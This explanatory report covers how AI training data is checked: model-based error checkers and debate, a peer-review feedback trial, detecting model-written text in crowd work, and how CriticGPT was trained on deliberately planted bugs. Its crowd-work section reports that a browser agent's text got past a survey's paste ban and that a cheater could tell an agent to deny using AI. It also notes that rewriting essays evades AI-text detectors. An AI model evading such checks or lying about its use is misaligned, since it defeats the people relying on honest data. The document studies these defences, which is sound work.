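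False alarms are common in independent tests as well. For *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company records, a model screened question-and-answer pairs for missing evidence, ambiguity and wrong answers. Three people then reviewed 50 pairs that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without seeing its decisions. They found nothing wrong with the accepted pairs, though with a sample of 50, as many as 6% of all accepted pairs could still be faulty. At least one person objected to 29 of the rejected pairs, so even by this lenient standard the model's precision was only 58%.

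### Solving the problem again

Criteria are of limited use for checking whether a difficult calculation is right. For PhD-level problems, Scale AI already had one expert solve the problem and a second solve it without seeing the first answer. The two experts discussed any disagreement, and another person made a final check. In 2025 the company described solve-then-debate, a system that puts language models through a similar process.

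Two models first solve the problem independently. If their answers differ from each other or from the annotator's, they debate over several rounds. A third model then judges whether the submitted answer and the reasoning behind it are correct. Solving first presumably matters because a model that first reads a plausible solution may simply accept it.

Scale AI tested the system on three sets of problems, each balanced so that half the answers were wrong. One was a private set of more than 500 problems by annotators with PhDs. Human reviewers had recorded the annotators' real mistakes. The other two sets were GPQA Diamond and the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, both public collections of very hard questions. Models had generated plausible wrong answers for these two sets.

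On the private set, the debate system caught 82% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. The models were fairly small open ones, which the company uses internally to keep customers' data on its own servers. Across the tests, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged rose by 29 percentage points on average.

The debate system's gain in errors caught was about twice its increase in false alarms, so it did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just flagging more of everything. The extra flags would still be expensive in normal use, where far fewer than half the answers are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong and false alarms rose by the average 29 points, the debate system would catch 59 more errors than the single model but also flag 261 more correct answers, each of which a highly paid expert would have to look at.

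Some of the apparent false alarms on Humanity's Last Exam may have been real errors, because its reference answers aren't fully reliable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to correct the exam, cites an estimate that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Other expert-written collections also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, after a review that Tech Jack Solutions describes as AI-assisted.

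It is also unclear how much debate itself contributed. Scale AI compared its system with one call to a single model at the largest reasoning budget available, but didn't report a comparison with a vote over several independent answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) made that comparison on standard question sets and found that voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covered 23 models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three question sets. That advantage disappeared against a vote over nine independent answers, although the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

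One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), which tested inferring product attributes that are implied but not stated. Debate scored 87.9% with ten calls to GPT-4o, compared with 86.7% for a vote and 85.7% for a single answer. Using a stronger model may help more than debate or voting. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a study in which every arrangement of a small model did worse than one call to a larger model from the same family.

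These experiments tested how well models answer questions, which isn't quite the same as judging someone else's answer. Still, they suggest that much of Scale AI's gain could have come from comparing two independent solutions. Using two different models may also have helped. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 64% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 43% for teams of identical agents.

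Scale AI then used the debate system in production, just before the final human review. The final reviewer flagged 1% of items, down from 9%, which the company presents as a fall in the human errors reaching that stage. A drop of this size is plausible, because if 9% of the answers were wrong and the system caught 82% of them, slightly under 2% would remain.

But the 1% includes only what the reviewer flagged, and nobody measured how many errors got past both the models and the reviewer. A reviewer who knows that the models have already approved an item, or who hasn't seen a bad one all day, may also read less carefully, and the number of flags would then fall further than the number of errors. To measure the remaining error rate, the company would need to have new experts solve a random sample of the approved problems without seeing the answers. The 1% also leaves out correct answers that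 the system sent back or removed.

An independent audit of medical questions used a similar method without the debate. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions, mostly ones that leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models got wrong. It chose its own answer before rating the published one. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answer, examined all 136 flags, and 125 stood.

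That looks like a precision of 92%, but it depends on the second reviewer's opinion, and solving the problem again turned up far more unclear questions than incorrect answers. Of the 60 flags that stood on questions where leading models disagreed, only four were for wrong answers and two for outdated ones. Another 39 were for ambiguous or flawed questions, and 15 were for answers with an equally defensible alternative.

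The audit also shows why a checker shouldn't treat agreement between models as proof. On 94 questions, all twelve models disagreed with the published answer, and at least eight chose the same alternative. The audit upheld the flag on 59 of these and kept the published answer on the other 35. A checker that compares answers also can't find a mistake that the expert and the models share.

### Feedback before the work is final

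Any of these checkers can send its findings to the annotator while there is still time to fix the work. When Toloka's system finds a problem, it points the annotator to the part that needs another look and asks questions meant to lead them to the mistake, without saying what the error is. Developers can see the agent's full reasoning. Toloka says it aims to help annotators improve over time, but it gives no figures on whether they do. A related tool, Toloka's Copilot, checks work against the guidelines while the expert is still producing it.

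Scale AI used its debate system to build an assistant for annotators. The system's models examine an attempted solution, and another model summarises possible mistakes and suggests how to proceed. The assistant never gives the correct answer directly, to avoid biasing the annotator. In one project with very hard problems, 87% of the annotators who engaged with its suggestions changed a wrong answer to the right one.

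Only 15% engaged with the assistant, however, so it led to a correction for about 13% of annotators (0.15 × 0.87). Those who engaged may have already suspected a mistake, and some might have found it without help. Scale AI also doesn't report how often the assistant led someone to abandon a correct answer, which could well have happened given how many correct answers the debate system flags.

Uber's annotators responded much more often, accepting and fixing 82% of the errors that the system flagged over a month of real use. Malreddy and colleagues count the remaining 18% as false alarms, but acceptance doesn't prove that a flag was right. In the team's own benchmark, only 62% to 67% of flags were correct, depending on the simulated annotator's skill. The rate may have been higher in real use because the mix of rules was easier, or because annotators found it quicker to satisfy the checker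 with a harmless change than to dispute a flag. The team also warns that annotators were gaining experience and the interface was improving over the same period.

None of these companies reports a control group. The best controlled evidence comes from the peer review of research papers. Like expert annotators, peer reviewers judge difficult work in writing, and nobody has an answer key. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference.

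The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The team randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback, which gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two copies of the model drafted comments on the review, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. The comments then had to pass four automatic tests, including that they were constructive and didn't just repeat the reviewer's words. The process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

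Reviewers saw the comments an hour after submitting a review and could revise the review or ignore the comments. Most comments were requests to make vague criticism more specific. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system classified 2,692 others as needing no feedback, and its comments on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. These percentages aren't fully comparable, because the first leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. Even if none of those were updated, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so selection raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points. Selection also made reviews 14 words longer on average. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to selected reviews, which Thakkar and colleagues interpret as greater engagement.

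The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The pairs came only from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't describe a typical review. The same model that wrote the suggestions estimated that reviewers used about 18% of them. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

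The trial shows that model feedback leads some experts to revise their work, but it didn't measure whether their judgments became more accurate. The system rarely flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. The trial therefore hardly tested feedback on factual and reasoning errors, which are the errors annotation companies mostly want to correct. Reviewers also lost nothing by ignoring the comments, whereas an annotator who ignores a flag may worry about not being paid.

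Two of the trial's smaller findings could be useful to those companies. Reviewers were more likely to revise if they submitted well before the deadline, and they followed a larger share of suggestions when they received fewer.

Feedback can also affect people's motivation. In *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, a randomized study, students revised an essay after reading feedback from a teacher, feedback from a language model or a neutral prompt. The model's feedback improved the writing about as much as the teacher's but did less for the students' motivation. Annotators may get feedback like this on every submission, so a small loss of motivation could add up.

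## Detecting low effort and pasted model text

Annotators can submit correct answers without doing the work themselves, and they can make mistakes even when they are careful. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer may submit something better than they could have written, and someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. Whether annotators need to do the work themselves depends on what the data is for. It may not matter who wrote a chemistry solution if it is correct, but a label chosen by a model doesn't show which replies people prefer.

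Companies therefore also examine how annotators work. Besides reviewing individual annotations, Scale AI runs three checks on its contributors. One estimates the likelihood that a model wrote the text, another looks for unusual patterns in how the person uses the site, and the third filters out spam and gibberish. The company gives no error rates for these checks. Most of the public evidence comes from academics who hire people through crowd-work platforms, chiefly Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and it may not apply to the experts that annotation companies recruit.

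### Estimates of model use

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how much crowd work was model-written. In June 2023 they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts, and collected 46 summaries. They trained a small classifier on human-written summaries from an older study and on ChatGPT summaries, then ran it on the new ones. It gave 21 of the 46 (46%) a probability above 50% of being model-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds. The uncertainty from the small sample is much larger, with 95% confidence intervals that together run from 20% to 61%. The task was also tempting to cheat on, because a model can easily do the laborious work of summarising a medical abstract.

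A month later, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to more than 160 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third used a model. They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine combinations of instructions and obstacles meant to prevent this. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 24.0% when people were directly asked not to use ChatGPT, and to 15.8% when pasting was also disabled. A gentler request to write "in your own words" made no clear difference.

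The suspected model summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones (40% versus 31%), so a check on quality alone would have favoured them. Prevention also has drawbacks. People directly told not to use a model kept fewer key terms, and *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* points out that a project that disables pasting can no longer use pasting as evidence.

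More recent estimates vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a model for their written answers. The Prolific figure represents four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 20 of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses and may have been working together. Every participant on both platforms had an approval rate above 98% for past work, which evidently didn't screen out model users.

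These figures include people who only had a model polish their own sentences, because Xu and Malkin couldn't tell polishing from wholesale generation. They also had no independent record of who had used a model, so their results for other signals show how well those signals match Xu and Malkin's own rule, which relied on pasting and participants' admissions.

### Time, clicks and pasting

Completion speed is one of the most commonly used signals. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of these, 44 had noticed model-written answers in their own crowdsourced data, and 28 of those 44 counted unusually fast completion as a sign.

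Completion time catches people who click through without reading, but it is a poor test for model use. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, people who admitted using a model took 22% less time than the others. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected model users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Anyone can get around a minimum time by leaving the page open, and a minimum also flags honest people who read quickly or know the task well.

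Leaving the page is no better as a signal. Xu and Malkin found that frequent switching to other browser tabs matched their suspicions with 79.9% accuracy. But they suspected only 46 of the 199 participants in this analysis, so classifying everyone as not suspected would have been 77% accurate. Careful annotators also leave the page, to look up a term or check a fact. Suspected participants clicked the mouse almost the same number of times as everyone else.

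Pasting is much more informative, provided the reviewer knows what the person pasted. A script in the web page can record key presses, copying and pasting, along with the text. In the 2023 Mechanical Turk study, all 15 summaries that the classifier labeled model-written at the strict threshold involved pasting, but so did 26 of the 31 it labeled human-written, often because workers had pasted phrases from the abstract and rearranged them.

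Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from somewhere else. They also flagged people who had pasted at least once for every open question, to catch anyone who gave a model a screenshot instead of copied text. One participant had pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's own interface, and deleted them before submitting.

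A person can evade these rules by retyping the model's answer, but that saves much less effort than pasting it. The rules also wrongly catch people who draft in a word processor, so a project that uses them should tell annotators to write in the box provided. Disabling pasting can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% arrived without any keystroke data, which suggests those participants had tampered with the script.

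Browser agents, models that operate web pages for a user, may make these records less useful. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three of them attempt the survey. Text from Perplexity's agent registered as pasted. Text from Claude's agent appeared without any pasting or key presses, which got it past the ban on pasting but is itself suspicious. When the survey asked whether the respondent had used AI, Claude's agent denied it in only one of 35 completed surveys. But a cheater could tell an agent to lie, and later agents may imitate typing more closely.

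### Repeated, empty and inconsistent answers

Blank answers and one-word replies to open questions are easy to filter out. Near-duplicates are slightly harder to catch, because two people who ask a chatbot the same question get similar but not identical text.

In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) generated 20 model answers to each survey question and measured how closely people's answers matched them, using lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, the method flagged 0.16% of answers from surveys done before ChatGPT and 2.12% of answers from later ones. At a looser threshold of 0.8, it flagged 1.56% and 5.46%.

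The method flagged few of the old answers, and those flags are false alarms. But it probably misses a lot of model text, because an answer won't match the prepared texts if the worker gave the model an unusual instruction or edited its output. It works better for opinions and explanations than for narrow factual questions, which honest people answer almost identically.

Very low similarity was also useful. Some of the later answers had nothing to do with the question. One offered to help and asked which question the person meant, so someone had evidently pasted a chatbot's reply without reading it.

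A reviewer can also compare one person's answers with each other. The suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's survey wrote longer and more polished answers than the other participants, but only 67% passed a simple multiple-choice reading question, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered that question correctly, so the suspected users had probably used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the other questions.

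Inconsistency is weaker evidence of low effort when the judgments are difficult. The careful annotators of VariErr NLI later rejected 15% of their own labels. Someone who submits only a model's answers might well look more consistent than those annotators did.

### Judging whether a model wrote the text

Detectors of model-written text use only the text itself. Some calculate how predictable each word is to a language model, since model text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are classifiers trained on examples of both. Both methods produce a score, and a project can adjust the threshold to control false alarms. Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a passage is different, because its answer doesn't come from a fixed calculation or a scoring rule trained for detection.

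Such impressions can be very unreliable. Zhang, Katoh and Pei asked four OpenAI models whether survey answers from 2021 were model-written, when any flag would almost certainly be a false alarm. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 6% on average, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged over 40%. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 31% of answers from 2023 and 2024, a clear rise, but its false-alarm rate on the 2021 surveys ranged from 1% to 14%, so it is hard to say how much of the 31% was model-written.

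A detector built for one task can do much better than a general-purpose one. The classifier that Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West developed for the Mechanical Turk study was 99% accurate on test summaries, whereas the commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. But the classifier needed examples that were certain to have been written by people. A new project has no such examples from before ChatGPT, and it can't be sure who wrote any it collects now.

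Detectors of model-written text are easy to evade. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors on college admission essays written by ChatGPT. Detection rates were as high as 100% at first, but after ChatGPT rewrote the essays in more literary language, no detector caught more than 13%. Annotators also tend to write the kinds of text that detectors handle worst. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which detectors did poorly on short passages and on model-written sentences that people had edited.

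The same seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. The false alarms fell sharply when ChatGPT improved the essays' vocabulary, so an honest non-native writer could have avoided suspicion by having ChatGPT edit their work.

That test dates from 2023. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. The manuscripts from 2018–2022 mostly predate ChatGPT, so flags on them count as false alarms. Here are six of the detectors:

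| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited versions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Human editing made some detectors more likely to flag the text and others less likely, even though the author and content stayed the same. The low rates in the last two rows are encouraging, but they don't show that those detectors are good, since a detector that never flagged anything would also have a false-alarm rate of zero.

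False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the kind of text. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.7% of them. This detector appears to be the same RoBERTa detector that flagged 93% of the academic manuscripts. A project therefore has to measure false alarms on its own material.

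Chambers and Kelley tested whether the detector is biased against autistic writers. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones, and the gap remained when they cut every post to 300 words. The difference is small, and they had to infer who was autistic from which forum people posted in. The detector is also too old for us to conclude much about current ones from these results.

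### Labels with no text to analyse

None of these detectors can work on multiple-choice labels, because a "B" copied from a model is identical to a "B" chosen after five minutes of thought. Only the pattern of an annotator's choices over many questions can reveal copying. The obvious check, agreement with other annotators, fails when several of them use the same model, because they will agree with each other more than honest people do.

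Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted a method called peer prediction to deal with this. Peer prediction scores people by how well their answers predict those of their peers, without needing to know the right answers. In the new version, the company first has a model label the same questions, then sorts the questions into groups by the model's label. Within each group, an annotator gains credit for agreeing with a peer on the same question and loses credit for agreeing with the peer's answer to a different question. For questions with two possible answers, the expected score is

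score = Σ P(k) × (agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions)

where the sum runs over the labels k that the model can give, P(k) is the share of questions to which it gave k, and both rates of agreement are measured within that group.

Suppose the model labels ten comments "not toxic" (the numbers are invented). A careful peer marks four of them toxic. The annotator under review also marks four toxic, three of them the same as the peer's, so the two agree on eight of the ten comments. If their answers were paired at random, both would be "toxic" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both "not toxic" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), for a total agreement of 52%.

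| Pair of annotators | Agree on the same comment | Agree on comments matched at random | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two careful people | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| A careful person and one who copies the model | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Two people who copy the model | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The copiers gain nothing, because their answers never vary within the group. Without the grouping, they would score higher than the careful people. If the model labeled ten more comments "toxic" and the results mirrored those of the first ten, two copiers would agree on all 20 comments but on only half of the random matches, for a score of 0.5. The two careful people would score 0.3.

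Real copiers may not match the company's labels exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently the next time. The method therefore assumes that, within the groups, two careful people have more in common than a careful person and a copier, or two copiers. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, careful work earns a higher expected score than simple cheating, such as copying a model or guessing on some questions. The proof treats annotators as interchangeable and questions as alike.

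Detecting subtler cheating requires a much stronger assumption. Someone might work out their own answer and then say "yes" if either they or the model thought so. To rule that out, the company's labels would have to account for nearly everything that the cheaters' labels have in common with each other and with the truth. This stronger assumption generally failed in tests with five models, though the weaker one generally held when the company and the cheaters used the same model. A company that doesn't know which model to suspect can score people against several and take the lowest result.

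To test the method, the team replaced some of the annotators in real datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied a model, answered at random or mostly repeated the most common label. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, a randomly chosen original annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the same method without the model's labels. On three datasets about hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the gain was only one or two percentage points. Older statistical methods often did better when few or no cheaters used a model.

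The method can also penalize honest annotators, because someone who sincerely agrees with the model on every question scores zero, just like someone who copied its answers. This will become more common if models come closer to careful human judgment, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only where human judgment is still the standard. The most capable model they tested was GPT-4, so the gap between people and today's models may be smaller than the one they found.

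### When an honest worker is flagged

Researchers often penalize workers on evidence of this quality. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed model-written answers. Of these, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Only five had used an automated detector. The most common signs were speed and a writing style that seemed to them like AI.

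A worker whose task is rejected can lose far more than the fee for that task. Xu and Malkin, for example, admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%. A worker with 100 approved tasks falls below that after three rejections and then can't join any project with the same rule.

Judging people on many submissions is safer than judging them on one only if the errors in the flags are independent. Adding up each person's flags, as the privacy project did, could be unfair with a style detector, because the detector will repeatedly flag someone whose natural English looks machine-written. Twenty such flags are hardly stronger evidence than one, even though the total looks damning. The reviewer needs another kind of evidence, such as a record of pasting.

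The kind of evidence also affects whether a worker can appeal. A plagiarism checker can show the copied source, but Chambers and Kelley note that an AI detector can't show anything comparable. A worker accused because of a probability has nothing specific to answer. A paste record at least describes an event, which the worker can explain, or they can show an earlier draft.

A project can also leave doubtful answers out of its data without punishing anyone. Xu and Malkin told participants beforehand that the page would record their typing and clicks, and they paid everyone, including those they suspected. They think Prolific's limits on rejecting work protect participants but probably also lead researchers to report too few cases. Paying for a suspect answer cost them $1.25. Paying for several hours of expert work costs much more, but an honest annotator who is refused payment for that work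 also loses much more.

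## How CriticGPT helps trainers find bugs in code

If a checker only marks an answer as wrong, the trainer still has to find the mistake. A critic comments on specific problems, so the trainer can go straight to the relevant line and judge it. This saves work only if checking a comment is easier than finding the problem unaided, which it should be for many kinds of error.

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained and tested models that summarise one aspect of a text and criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, the text describes a king who turns out, in its last words, to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique is that it should mention the video game.

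In the main experiment, annotators listed every fault they could find in a summary. Half worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit, and they listed about 50% more faults. When the summaries were written by a model, annotators with critiques found faults in 78% of them and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for annotators working alone.

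People might list more faults because they accept whatever the model suggests. To test this, Saunders and colleagues included summaries that other annotators had written to mislead, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Assisted annotators found the intended flaw 45% of the time, and unassisted ones 27% of the time. The annotators who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, and 73% of the unassisted ones. Assistance therefore led people to write more critiques of about the same accuracy. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

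Most of the additional faults were minor, and the annotators relied heavily on the model. They adopted about as many of its critiques as unassisted people found in total, so only about a third of the items on their lists could have been their own. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

These early critics learned by imitating critiques that people had written. CriticGPT, a code-reviewing model that OpenAI announced in June 2024, learned instead from people's rankings of critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built and tested. The critic is a GPT-4 model that receives a question and an answer in Python. It quotes passages from the answer and comments on each.

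In one example, a user asks for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes that line and warns that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir_private", would pass the check. It also warns about symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another place on the disk, and suggests a Python function that compares paths folder by folder.

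That comment identifies a real security hole. But in the same critique, CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked to write to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstates the severity of the other problems in this code.

### Planting bugs to train the critic

Most of CriticGPT's training material came from a procedure called tampering. A trainer inserted a subtle bug into code from a ChatGPT answer, then wrote an explanation of the bug as if she had found it in a review.

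One such answer was a function that makes a list of n empty lists. The original code created n separate lists. The trainer changed it to create one empty list and repeat it n times. The result looks the same when printed, but all n entries refer to the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. The trainer's explanation described this problem.

The trainer also had access to a critic, and the team asked her to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule mostly removes bugs that the critic nearly always finds. A bug that the critic catches half the time has about an 88% chance of passing (1 − 0.5³), and one that it catches nine times in ten has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). The team didn't strictly enforce the rule, but reports that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team also replaced the trainers' critic twice during the project, so trainers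 tested some bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

After planting the bug, the same trainer compared four critiques of the altered code: three by models, and her own explanation. She rated each on a seven-point scale for whether it

- mentioned the planted bug
- covered all clear and severe problems
- contained at least one nitpick, meaning a real but trivial problem
- contained at least one spurious finding, meaning a problem that doesn't exist
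- was concise.

The trainer then gave each critique an overall score relative to the others. A more experienced reviewer rechecked a random selection of this work, covering 14% of the median trainer's tasks.

The remaining steps apply the RLHF procedure that produced ChatGPT to critiques. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. The paper describes tampered answers as the large majority of the training data, but its token counts imply a more even mixture of about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones.

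People are paid to add bugs to working code, even though ChatGPT makes plenty of mistakes by itself, because critiques are hard to rank without a known error. Suppose that four critiques of an unmodified answer contain nine different claims, some of them about a library that the trainer has never used. She has to investigate each claim, and she can't easily tell whether there is a worse bug that none of the four mentions. She may well prefer the critique that sounds most confident. Another trainer might prefer a different one, and the reward model would then learn from contradictory rankings. Many unmodified answers also have no severe bug to find.

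In the list example, she knows what the serious bug is, so she can quickly separate the critiques that mention the shared list from those that only complain about the function's name. Trainers agreed with each other more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed much more on which critiques they preferred overall for tampered code than for ordinary low-rated code with no bug description.

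The team also trained critics without any tampered answers, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 graded that comparison, so the evidence is weaker than for the main results, which come from human ratings.

Ranking against a known bug also has drawbacks. Trainers tended to rate their own explanations higher than other people later did. The critic also learned which kinds of bugs trainers tend to plant. After reinforcement learning, it left out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs, and it improved less on natural errors than on planted ones.

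### Choosing how many problems to report

Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug. However, models that caught more real problems also invented more false ones.

They therefore added a search that makes the number of claims adjustable. It starts by inserting the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, and the search keeps the two critiques with the highest reward scores. It then forces another quotation and generates four continuations of each, again keeping the best two. After three such extensions, it has produced 28 critiques of various lengths (4 + 3 × 8). From these, it selects the critique with the highest value of

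score = reward + modifier × number of highlighted passages

where the reward is the reward model's score for the whole critique. The modifier is how much reward the search will give up for one more highlighted passage. For example, suppose the search has produced these three critiques (the numbers are invented):

| Critique | Highlighted passages | Reward | Score if modifier is 0.1 | Score if modifier is 0.5 | Score if modifier is 1 |
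| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | **2.5** | 4.5 |
| Long | 5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 2.1 | **4.6** |

The medium critique has two more passages than the short one and a reward that is 0.5 lower, so it scores higher than the short one once the modifier exceeds 0.25. The long critique adds a fifth passage that lowers the reward by another 0.9, perhaps because the comment is spurious, so it scores highest only if the modifier exceeds 0.9. Raising the modifier therefore reduces the risk of leaving out a real bug but allows more doubtful comments.

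The developers can change this setting without retraining the critic. They tried four values, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but also contained more nitpicks and spurious findings. Most of the published results use the setting that averages four passages.

The same search with the same reward model also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they remained less precise than CriticGPT's. Nobody knows which setting is best for producing training data. To find out, OpenAI would have to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a chatbot on each set, which McAleese and colleagues consider too expensive.

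### Bugs caught by trainers and critics

The team tested the critics on two sets of code with known bugs. The first contained planted bugs that the team had held back from training. The second contained ChatGPT answers with natural bugs that a trainer had caught during ordinary rating work.

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the trainers did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The paper shows these rates as bars without exact values, but a separate chart compares five versions of the two models on an axis marked at 70% and 80%, which suggests that all of them caught roughly that share. The tampering process had filtered out some bugs that were easy for a model to catch, so the choice of bugs shouldn't have favoured the models over people.

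The trainers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues think the trainers did worse than the models mainly because they wrote fewer comments. The trainers also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some of the bugs were hard. The team believes that some people could outperform the models, so the result applies to the trainers OpenAI employed, not to the best programmers.

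Training specifically for critique made a large difference. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT missed even without the search.

Other trainers then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On planted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The margin was smaller on natural bugs:

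| Comparison on natural bugs | First one preferred | 69% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CriticGPT or an unassisted trainer | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A trainer with CriticGPT or an unassisted trainer | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A tie counts as half a win for each side. The intervals look narrow partly because they are 69% intervals. The more common 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, at roughly 58% to 67% for the first row.

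The table also shows that CriticGPT's critiques were preferred over human critiques and over ChatGPT's at rates that both round to 63%. The paper's summary and OpenAI's announcement are therefore both correct, although the summary gives the often-quoted 63% for the comparison with humans and the announcement gives it for the comparison with ChatGPT.

CriticGPT's smaller advantage on natural bugs is probably closer to what a trainer would see in normal work. But the collection of natural bugs contains only those a trainer had already noticed. These tend to be easier for people to find, which makes the human critiques look better. The collection also can't be used to test whether CriticGPT finds the natural bugs that trainers miss, which are the ones OpenAI most needs help with.

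### Trainers working with the critic

To test CriticGPT as an assistant, McAleese and colleagues gave trainers review forms pre-filled with its critiques. Trainers could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones.

Assisted trainers wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unassisted trainers, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques had fewer nitpicks and spurious findings than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted trainers. The comparisons with CriticGPT fit how the trainers used the form, since deleting false comments makes a critique more precise but not more complete.

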